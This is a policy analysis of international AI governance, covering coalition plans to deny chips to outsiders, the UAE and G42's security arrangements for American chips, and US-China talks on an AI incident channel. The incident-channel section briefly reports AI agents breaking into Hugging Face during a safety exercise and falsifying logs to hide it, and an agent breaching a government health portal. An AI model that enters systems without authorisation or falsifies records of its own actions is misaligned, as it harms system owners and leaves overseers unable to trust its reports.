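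Outsiders are a central problem for this agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

In a later essay, the MIRI Technical Governance Team lists subtler ways in which outsiders could weaken the coalition. Members have to pay to monitor even harmless outsiders. A member could secretly move its research abroad, or lose a few key scientists to a country with no restrictions. Companies that have to follow the rules would also lobby against joining if less careful foreign rivals could undercut them.

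The team mainly proposes denying outsiders chips and the machines for making them. Members would also ban AI services from non-member countries, and nobody under their jurisdiction could fund, teach or assist prohibited research anywhere. An outsider's existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

A state that joined would gain supervised access to the coalition's computing for approved uses, and poorer members would receive technical help and have part of their monitoring costs covered. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and the United States and China would also verify compliance independently.

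Members would begin with transparency and confidence-building and take on heavier commitments as verification improved. The team expects the largest economies to join early and pay for most of the monitoring when it is most expensive, so that smaller countries can join later at lower cost. This would help with countries' reluctance to join first. The plan does not explain what would bring in the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

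Under the draft, if a state, member or not, appeared to be moving towards superintelligence, the coalition would take "protective actions", starting with sanctions, then escalating to cyberattacks on the project and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware.

### A treaty with no penalty for outsiders

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would allow development above a computing threshold only if it passed audits. National AI safety institutes would test models during and after development, with access to their internal workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private firms could audit security and management, and an international body might inspect facilities to reduce suspicion between states.

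The three authors say the treaty would need both the United States and China, but their recommended terms contain no penalty for staying out and no specific reward for joining. This is odd, because their review of earlier proposals finds that trade and benefit-sharing are the most promising incentives. One proposal they discuss, by Robert Trager and colleagues, would have an international organisation certify countries' AI regulation. To be certified, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. This is close to the Montreal rule, and adding it would strengthen the treaty.

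| Agreement | What an outsider loses | What joining brings | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Trade in CFCs and products containing them | Extra time and compliance costs, for developing countries | Members' reports, a committee of five members, air sampling |
| O'Keefe | Chips, cloud computing, high-risk models | Subsidised AI, computing capacity, training or cash | International experts, other members, intelligence services |
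| Scher and colleagues | Chips, chip-making machines, AI exports | Supervised computing, technical help, security | A technical body, with separate American and Chinese checks |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | AI safety institutes, private auditors, perhaps international inspectors |

### How much notice should a departing member give?

A member may want to leave because an outsider is catching up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses this case to work out how long a departing member should have to wait. Finke assumes an agreement between China and the NATO countries that caps the computing used for training. In the example, a non-signatory that was far behind has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The wait should be short enough for members to leave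 in time to stay ahead.

Suppose that the outsider needs B months to build, members take D months to notice, and the notice period is N months. A member that gives notice at once is free after D + N months. To be free by the time the data centre opens, it needs

N ≤ B − D

Finke gives two figures for B, 12 months for the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre and about four months for the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre. Finke chooses the shorter time and recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier survey.

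The recommendation leaves no time for members to detect construction. If they took two months to notice it, they would remain bound for two months after the data centre opened. That may be tolerable, since the outsider would still have to train its model and the members already have data centres of their own. Finke notes that the figure would have to fall if construction became faster, and that the calculation does not hold if members can reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth.

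Finke sees withdrawal as insurance against outsiders, but the MIRI Technical Governance Team sees a departing member as an especially dangerous future outsider. Under MIRI's draft, a withdrawing state would have 12 months to help disable its own large chip clusters, and it would still face protective action if it later raced for superintelligence.

The choice depends on whether the coalition can stop outsiders from building frontier AI. If it can, members don't need a quick exit, and Finke would not recommend any withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building it. Otherwise, few governments would agree to disable their chips before leaving. But with a four-month exit, one member's notice could prompt the others to prepare to leave too.

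### Exclusion may speed up domestic chip-making

A state that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make them, just as India built its own reactors when suppliers cut it off. O'Keefe acknowledges that China is trying to build an independent chip industry despite export controls, and that success would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless China were admitted. O'Keefe therefore leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies.

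MIRI's researchers reply by including China as a founding member. They argue that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, it would be "virtually impossible" for any other country to make state-of-the-art chips. This is convincing for almost every other country, given how few companies control the supply chain. But the argument assumes that China has already joined. Denying chips cannot bring in China, the outsider that matters most, so the coalition would have to win it over in some other way.

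Outsiders could also do more with the chips they have. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that a state with few chips would need many years to cancel out the coalition's computing advantage through better algorithms, although it accepts that this could eventually happen. Scher and colleagues, however, observe that models trained with a given amount of computing are rapidly becoming more capable. Their draft lets the technical body lower the thresholds at short notice, but the new thresholds would bind only members, so delay favours outsiders.

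### A coalition of suppliers can look like a cartel

The countries that control AI chips would decide who else may have them. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council. MIRI's team argues that without a ban on outsiders' AI services, firms that cut corners on safety would undercut the coalition's own firms, but firms that only wanted less competition would ask for the same ban.

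Scher and colleagues defend the small council on the grounds that it reflects where power already lies and can change the rules quickly. The council could add other states later. O'Keefe's proposal is more generous to outsiders. It would open membership to most states that accept the rules, let poorer countries help design the benefits, and use formal procedures to restrain the most powerful members.

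Neither answer gives poorer states as much say as the Montreal Protocol, which gave them half the seats on its fund's committee and a blocking vote. An AI coalition could copy that arrangement for its shared computing without giving up control of safety rules. It could also copy the protocol's exception for outsiders that comply, by selling chips to a state that accepts inspection but refuses to sign. The United States has already sold chips to the UAE in return for security promises, without a treaty.

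An embargo on chips would also do more collateral damage than the ban on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol's members exempted technology for substitutes and recycling from their export restrictions, so an outsider could still buy what it needed to comply. O'Keefe points out that AI chips have many beneficial uses. The hardware that trains a dangerous model can also run a hospital's software. Monitored cloud access would reduce the damage if the outsider trusted the supplier.

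### Protective action may lead to war

MIRI's draft agreement goes further than the Montreal Protocol, whose parties never threatened to bomb CFC factories. The draft allows the coalition to destroy an outsider's hardware in extreme cases, and an outsider with nuclear weapons might retaliate.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that a single unsafe superintelligence would be worse than a nuclear war, and that the coalition would escalate gradually and limit the damage. It expects the threat alone to deter most projects. But it concedes that if only some states join, members may need increasingly invasive and destabilising measures, and it warns that a state might race to finish if it thought others could not stop it in time.

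The team cites North Korea as a good example of how governments can treat a country that pursues dangerous technology. Sanctions imposed heavy costs on North Korea, but it built its weapons and kept them. If the team is right about superintelligence, an outsider that built it despite sanctions would cause a catastrophe for everyone, so the case better supports acting before an outsider has the chips than relying on punishment afterwards.

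Another danger is that intelligence services could mistake a permitted data centre for a prohibited one. A member could show inspectors what its chips were doing, but an outsider could only offer assurances. Even an honest state therefore has a reason to join, though it may regard an invitation backed by the threat of attack as coercion. O'Keefe's coalition would avoid that problem by limiting its penalties to expulsion and the loss of supplies, but it would have little influence over a state that could make its own chips.

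## The UAE and G42 trade security assurances for access to American chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has money and energy for data centres but makes no advanced AI chips, and American companies have needed Commerce Department licences to ship them there. Since 2023 the country's main AI company, G42, has won access by cutting its Chinese ties and promising to guard the chips. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the company negotiates with something close to the authority of the state. The checks it has accepted cover where the chips are and who uses them, but not the safety of the AI models that customers train on them.

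### Chinese suppliers out, Microsoft in, 2023 to 2024

American officials distrusted G42 because of its dealings with China. Middle East Eye, citing the Financial Times, reported that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and helped extend the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, calls the report unconfirmed.

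In December 2023 G42 announced that it would stop using Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, as Fortune (2023) reported. G42 also said it would remove Huawei equipment from its systems, and it gave up its investments in Chinese companies. However, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that a fund overseen by Tahnoon took over those investments.

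In return, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement binds only the companies, although they consulted the US and UAE governments while drafting it and took suggestions from members of Congress. According to Microsoft (2025), it covers cybersecurity and physical security, export controls, data protection, "responsible AI", and know-your-customer checks on who is renting the computers.

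A contract like this lets Microsoft hold G42 to its promises, but the US government's leverage over the company came from export licences. At this stage the government mainly wanted to end Chinese involvement. In June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the Microsoft deal a positive development because it had pushed out Huawei, according to Fortune (2024).

### Licences with conditions, 2024 to 2025

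The Commerce Department approved the first chips under the partnership in September 2024, for a data centre that Microsoft would run. Axios' sources said that Microsoft had to keep out personnel from countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, and anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China. They also said that nobody from the embargoed countries could use the chips to train models. By the end of the Biden administration, Microsoft had licences for the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip that the company uses as a unit of measurement.

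President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025 produced a much larger plan. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, the UAE's ambassador to Washington described a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and Emirati investment in American digital infrastructure. The UAE promised that approved organisations would keep the chips in a "Regulated Technology Environment" with regular audits. In return, it could buy up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, about 100,000 of them for G42, according to reports summarised in IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

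The risk from such numbers depends on how much computing power one company can gather. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) thought tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be manageable, but more than about 400,000 Nvidia H100s, or their equivalent, over two years would put Gulf companies on track to build data centres as large as those frontier developers use. They wanted any deal to require regular reports on where the chips were and to preserve enough leverage for Washington to cut off supply if the buyer broke the rules.

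Approvals came slowly and went first to American companies. In September 2025 Microsoft obtained licences for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s. The following month, after the UAE had agreed to invest in the United States, Washington approved sales to American companies in the UAE but not to G42. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) quotes a G42 spokesperson saying that the company had built its security to "meet and exceed license conditions". The article added that G42 had little left to offer, because its protocols already met industry standards.

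In November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, received the same allowance on the same day.

### How the checks are meant to work

A chip in Abu Dhabi can help a Chinese military laboratory if someone ships it to China or if the laboratory uses it over the internet.

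Physical protection deals with the first danger. Semafor describes locked-down data centres that contain only Western hardware, to avoid hidden Chinese access. The AI computers are on separate systems from the cameras and cooling equipment, so an intruder who takes over a camera can't easily reach the AI computers. G42 screens workers, visitors and customers, and Chinese nationals are not allowed to work there.

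Remote misuse is harder to stop because the chips never leave the building. The Regulated Technology Environment restricts who can log in, records what users do and separates regulated chips from other systems. According to Semafor, sensors also track computing levels in real time. An unusual rise might mean a customer is building a model large enough to raise national security concerns.

In February 2026 G42 announced its "intent to develop" a further layer, the assurance framework. It has three main elements:

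- Cryptographic tracking would record how customers use the chips, down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.
- End-user verification would check that the people and companies behind those uses are who they claim to be.
- A "common operating picture" would show American officials, continuously, where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised.

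Cryptography can make a usage record very hard to alter, but the record is little help if a Chinese laboratory opened the account through a front company. G42 did not explain in the announcement who would hold the cryptographic keys or how officials could test the data they were shown.

Combs's *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department's undersecretary for economic affairs, told Congress that the framework, then still a plan, was a voluntary pilot that "could allow" American policymakers "total transparency" about who was using the clusters. A few weeks later, the State Department described the Regulated Technology Environment as already operational but said G42 and its American partners were only "exploring" the common operating picture, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*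 (2026). The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, which dates from after July 2026, says G42 is piloting the common operating picture.

| Measure | Status | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Locked sites, separate systems, screening | In operation | Semafor |
| Monitoring of computing levels | In operation | Semafor |
| Regulated Technology Environment | In operation | State Department |
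| Common operating picture | Pilot | UAE Embassy |
| Cryptographic tracking | Planned in February 2026, then part of the pilot | G42, UAE Embassy |
| End-user verification | Planned in February 2026, then part of the pilot | Helberg, UAE Embassy |

In most of the measures already in operation, G42 monitors its own buildings. This is good security, but it becomes verification only when someone else examines the evidence. The Commerce Department has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities, and the 2025 partnership promised audits. A working common operating picture would add a great deal, provided that American officials could check what it showed against what was in the buildings.

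### Chips are checked and models are not

An approved customer could train a model that gave useful help with biological weapons and still pass every one of these checks. The 2024 licence restricted who could train models but set no standard for the results. Monitoring of computing levels comes closest to a safety check, but it measures the size of a training run and can't show whether the finished model is dangerous. The assurance agreement covers "responsible AI", but Microsoft's description of the agreement mentions no test that a model must pass before release and no duty to report accidents.

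G42 doesn't have to train its models in the UAE either. In late 2024 it was training Jais, its Arabic and English language model, with the chipmaker Cerebras in American data centres, so even perfect monitoring in Abu Dhabi would not have detected the training.

The UAE arrangement has an advantage over India's for its narrower purpose. Imported fuel could free India's own uranium for weapons, but the UAE makes no advanced chips that imports could free for other work. EnterpriseAM notes that the UAE would need the same American approvals to buy from Nvidia's rivals AMD and Qualcomm.

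### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department replaced case-by-case licences with a standing permission. Its notice, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took the UAE off two lists of countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons. It moved the country to Country Group A:5, alongside close American allies. These buyers in the UAE can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence:

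- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- G42 and its cloud computing unit, Core42, until 6 April 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, and their subsidiaries.

Everyone else in the country still needs a licence, though the department intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Steptoe, a law firm, says G42 and Core42 may receive only chips and related computing items without a licence. They can't use the new exception for military and other sensitive goods, which is open to the government agencies and the American companies.

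The November approval allowed up to 35,000 chips and imposed reporting requirements. The July rule sets no limit for G42, and its entry for the company contains no security conditions. The ordinary bans on dangerous uses and blacklisted customers still apply, and other agreements between the two governments may also bind G42. But the public evidence that the monitoring will continue is largely the company's own statements. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said at a security conference that "we are still going to implement what we designed", according to The National. He dismissed suggestions that G42 would relax its controls.

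He may well be right, since G42 wants the permission renewed. But the United States gave up its power to approve each sale before the common operating picture was ready. It had made a similar mistake with India, where suppliers opened trade almost six years before the Additional Protocol took effect.

### The war with Iran and the Trump family's business

In the notice, the department credits the UAE with effective export controls, but it also gives reasons unrelated to protecting chips. It says the UAE "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and mentions more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

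*U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports that the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. After the war began, UAE officials went directly to the White House to ask again for better export status, citing India, whose trade benefits improved after it became a Major Defense Partner in 2016. They got a warmer reception this time.

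Tahnoon also has business ties to the president's family. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, an investment vehicle he backs agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale of the stake. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and a World Liberty spokesman called claims of a link to chip policy "100% false". Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that he had not discussed the UAE's chips with the Trump family or the company's executives. The timing justifies an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the investment secured the UAE's access to the chips.

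Critics in Congress also say that the department has not shown its evidence on security. In an August letter, House Democrats complained that it had loosened controls without "justification or evidence" that it had reduced the risk of diversion (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren refers to reported warnings from the department's own staff (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that being a great partner against Iran does not show that a country can keep a data centre secure.

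Verification probably earned the early part of the concession. Microsoft already did business with G42, but it invested its $1.5 billion only after G42 had announced the break with its Chinese suppliers, and the September 2024 licence came with detailed conditions. The State Department was still tying access to "demonstrable security compliance" in spring 2026. Verification explains the later steps less well. In October 2025 G42 was already advertising much the same security, and Washington passed it over. A month later Humain received an allowance equal to G42's, although June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that it isn't clear whether Saudi Arabia has a comparable system of checks. Between spring and July 2026, the most visible change was the UAE's part in the war. Officials may have seen unpublished audit results, but on the public record, security looks more like a requirement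 for access than the reason the UAE received so much of it.

Few other states could offer airstrikes or a $1.4 trillion investment pledge, so they can't conclude from the UAE's success that accepting inspection will get them chips. The alliance also weakens the incentive to comply. If Washington found a violation, it might hesitate to punish an ally that had just fought beside it, which lowers p_cheat in the model described at the start. If the alliance soured, G42 might lose access even with a perfect record, which raises p_honest. Together, these effects narrow the range of penalties that would work.

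### Becoming an American company

In its explanation of the rule, the Commerce Department states that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply to keep their approval. Export lawyers told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause. Becoming a U.S. company might mean registering in an American state, selling a majority to American investors, or putting the most sensitive operations under a separate American board. The regulation itself ends the approval on that date unless the department gives notice otherwise, and doesn't mention becoming a U.S. company. As worded, it might require a new decision even if G42 became American.

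The application route is quick on paper. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

American ownership would give Washington direct legal authority over a company that it now has to persuade. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had recommended joint ventures or American subsidiaries for this reason. But it would seriously weaken G42's offer of "sovereign AI" to governments that want their data beyond the reach of foreign law, because American courts can order American companies to hand over data stored anywhere. People familiar with the discussions told the Wall Street Journal that G42 still plans to become a mostly American-owned company. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring.

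The deadline gives Washington leverage, though it works slowly. AI chips last three to five years, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, so G42 will have to keep buying. But a refusal in April would stop only new licence-free purchases. G42 would keep the chips it already had, and those that arrive just before the deadline could run until 2030 or later. Unlike India, which found other uranium suppliers within months of its waiver, the UAE would have no comparable alternative supplier.

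Politics in Washington may matter as much as what G42's monitors record. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and have told the UAE to expect investigations into its payments to the Trump family, according to *Trump family took billions from Arab monarchies*, an article in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times that relays The Washington Post. Abu Dhabi also has leverage, because a refusal to renew would also hurt American companies. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own parts of G42, and Emirati funds have invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

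## The United States and China move from a failed meeting to an incident channel

G42 won its American chips partly by breaking with China, the main target of the chip controls. China and the United States host most frontier developers, so any arrangement that leaves out either country covers only some of those developers. Between May 2024 and November 2026, the two governments went from a meeting that produced nothing to a written promise to warn each other about AI incidents, though neither has agreed to let the other check anything.

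### Geneva and Peru, 2024

At a meeting near San Francisco in 2023, President Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI. Officials from both countries met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

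China's state radio called the exchange constructive but also reported that China had objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. So both sides agree that China raised the restrictions. The Americans saw this as a change of subject, while the Chinese evidently considered the restrictions relevant to the discussion.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), attributes the meeting's failure to mismatched delegations. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Better-matched delegations might have kept the conversation on AI risks, but they would not have removed the suspicion that Sullivan describes.

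In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the quoted words cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could use AI to detect missile launches or recommend targets and still leave that decision to a person.

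As MacCarthy and Schonander point out, the statement was not a formal agreement, and neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. The two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Nobody can verify the promise, because neither government would open its nuclear command system to its main rival. It is believable mainly because neither leader would want to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine.

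Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found it had little interest. The two governments held no official AI dialogue for more than two years after Geneva.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit, May 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and that it would not release the model to the public. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

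Both countries were alarmed, but Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could repair their systems. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The United States could have offered supervised access for defensive work as a concession and withdrawn it at any time. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the idea was "politically radioactive" in Washington.

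After the summit, each side described the outcome differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue". According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the two governments did not formalise even that dialogue in May. A serious effort to keep models from non-state actors would restrict Chinese companies far more than American ones, because almost all of China's models are open-weight.

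### The September texts

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, held 12 hours of talks in New York on 20 September, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. Bessent said afterwards that Washington wanted "an incident line" for constant communication. The next step, he added, would be shared protocols for the worst threats, including AI agents that nobody can control and non-state actors who use AI to develop cyber or biological weapons.

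*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes a 24 September post in which Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. But two days later, both governments had published a commitment to do something new.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two almost identical texts. In both, the countries announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by or in November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

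This was the first time the two governments had made matching written promises to share information about AI incidents. AP's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* describes the Chinese statement, which also covered trade and military communications, as one page long and light on details. The sentence on the channel does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

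Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports, citing China's commerce ministry, that Bessent and He lead the AI dialogue under the existing trade consultation mechanism. The ministry's full statement places AI between financial services and an extension of the two countries' tariff truce, in a list that also includes coal and passenger flights. The trade teams had already met eight times since 2025, so the dialogue immediately gained a working organisation. But trade disputes could now disrupt it, and the extended truce runs only to 10 January 2027.

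### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent raised expectations that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The best-known result appears only in American accounts. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general version from the Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump the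 countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

Trump also announced that the two had agreed on some "joint guardrails". The White House did not respond when a reporter asked for details, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, which operations count as major, or how much human involvement is enough. Human involvement could cover both a commander who approves each strike and one who switches on an autonomous system in the morning and leaves it running. The dispute over sampling in North Korea showed that an unwritten understanding is worth little once one side denies it, and the United States and China have not given the same account of what they agreed.

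By early December, neither government appears to have announced that Bessent and He had held the session due by the end of November or that the incident channel was open.

### What a working incident channel needs

The usual models for an incident channel come from the Cold War. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, a Homeland Security News Wire excerpt from a 2024 article by Christian Ruhl, recommends two of them, the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow and the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971. Under the 1971 agreement, each government promised to notify the other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Each government owned its weapons, so it could expect its own forces to report an accident. An AI incident is more likely to begin inside a private company, and the government may not know about it.

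Recent incidents show what the channel would have to handle. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Suppose that an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network in the same way. A useful warning would require four things:

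1. The company has a legal duty to tell its own government quickly.
2. Officials can compare the incident with an agreed threshold for notifying the other country.
3. A named office, with staff who understand the technology, can reach its counterpart at any hour.
4. Both sides have rules for protecting what they share, so that the warning can include enough detail to stop the agent.

None of the four was fully in place by December 2026.

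| Requirement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic reporting duty | No federal duty, but laws in some states | Broad power over companies, but they do not supply the information needed |
| Notification threshold | None announced | None announced |
| Named staff | Bessent leads the dialogue; no office announced for the channel | He Lifeng leads the dialogue; no office announced for the channel |
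| Protection of sensitive information | No rules announced | No rules announced |

The missing reporting duty is the most basic problem, because a government cannot share information it does not have. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, report that two federal bills on the subject have stalled in Congress. A White House task force is designing ways to report incidents but cannot make companies use them. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, so the government has limited means of checking what companies tell it.

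China has the opposite problem. Its government can order companies to report, and its internet regulator has recently required safety tests and protection against loss of control. But several ministries and agencies share the work, and China has no single specialist body to receive and interpret a technical warning.

Experts disagree on the threshold. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would give earlier warning than Chan's, which might not be met until the harm had occurred. But Triolo's would also produce more reports, each of which might embarrass a company.

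Staffing looks easier to fix. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Xiao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, adds that the people who understand frontier AI mostly work in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. The contacts will therefore not be much use unless they can reach engineers quickly.

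Protecting secrets is harder, because a good warning may reveal that a company has an unreleased model or explain how its agent got into a network. The recipient could use either against the sender. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well both sides protect such information.

The recipient also has to believe the warning. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government could assure the other that a break-in by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. Chinese engineers could check the technical details against their own logs, but they could not check the claim about intent, because an attacker would also call the break-in an accident. A warning sent before they noticed the intrusion would therefore be more convincing than an explanation sent afterwards.

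No inspections back up the channel, though in some cases a cover-up would be easy to discover. If an agent enters another country's network, that country may find it and realize it was never warned. If a model escapes control inside a laboratory and the staff contain it, the other government will probably never hear about it. Governments therefore have the least incentive to report near misses, even though both countries could learn the most from them about future risks.

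### Chinese officials suspect that safety means containment

Many Chinese statements on AI safety also warn about who benefits from the rules. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. In July 2026 Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but in the same remarks opposed "overstretching the national security concept". When Amodei called for slower development in September, Chinese state-backed media accused him of "fearmongering" to give the United States an advantage.

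American statements give Chinese officials some reason for suspicion. Amodei's essay argued that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead" in the same interview in which he announced the agreement on military AI. A person can sincerely want both safety and an American lead, but a Chinese official cannot easily tell which motive lies behind a particular proposal.

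Trump expressed a mirror image of this suspicion when he called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China.

### "AI safety in parallel" and its critics

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, proposes avoiding this problem by not negotiating limits. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country makes its own systems safer because it believes its security requires this, whatever the other does. The two governments then share some of what they learn, such as emerging threats and ways to test whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control.

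Some safety techniques also make models more capable, so Sheehan would share only those that improve safety much more than capability. For example, he would want even an adversary to adopt a method that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. The United States could in turn learn from China's system of registering and testing models, without copying its censorship.

Sheehan does not expect either side to trust the other's promises. If Chinese officials say they are testing for a danger, American experts can ask detailed questions and judge whether the officials have thought about it seriously. The answers are evidence of the officials' competence, but not of their compliance. Sheehan accepts that officials who understand a risk may still do nothing about it. But he argues that without any information, each side will assume the other is racing recklessly and use that as a reason to race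 too.

He rejects a deal in which China does more on safety and the United States loosens its chip controls in return. He argues that safety work is complex and keeps changing, so a government that does it only to win a concession will do it badly. If Chinese officials want only that bargain, he would walk away. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and would also keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda. They want the two sides to discuss how to make open-weight models more secure, but don't want the United States to press China to restrict them.

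Sheehan's argument is strongest for research and testing, where an outsider cannot easily tell good work from bad. It is weaker for steps that an outsider can easily check, such as reporting an incident within a day or letting inspectors count the chips in a building. Argentina and Brazil did not need pure motives to let each other's inspectors weigh uranium. A supplier could trade chips for such steps in an incremental exchange.

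Parallel safety also doesn't lead countries to take precautions that would set them back in the race. A government may improve its tests for its own benefit, but it is unlikely to delay a powerful model unless its rival does too. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a possible bonus and concedes that his approach may not be enough.

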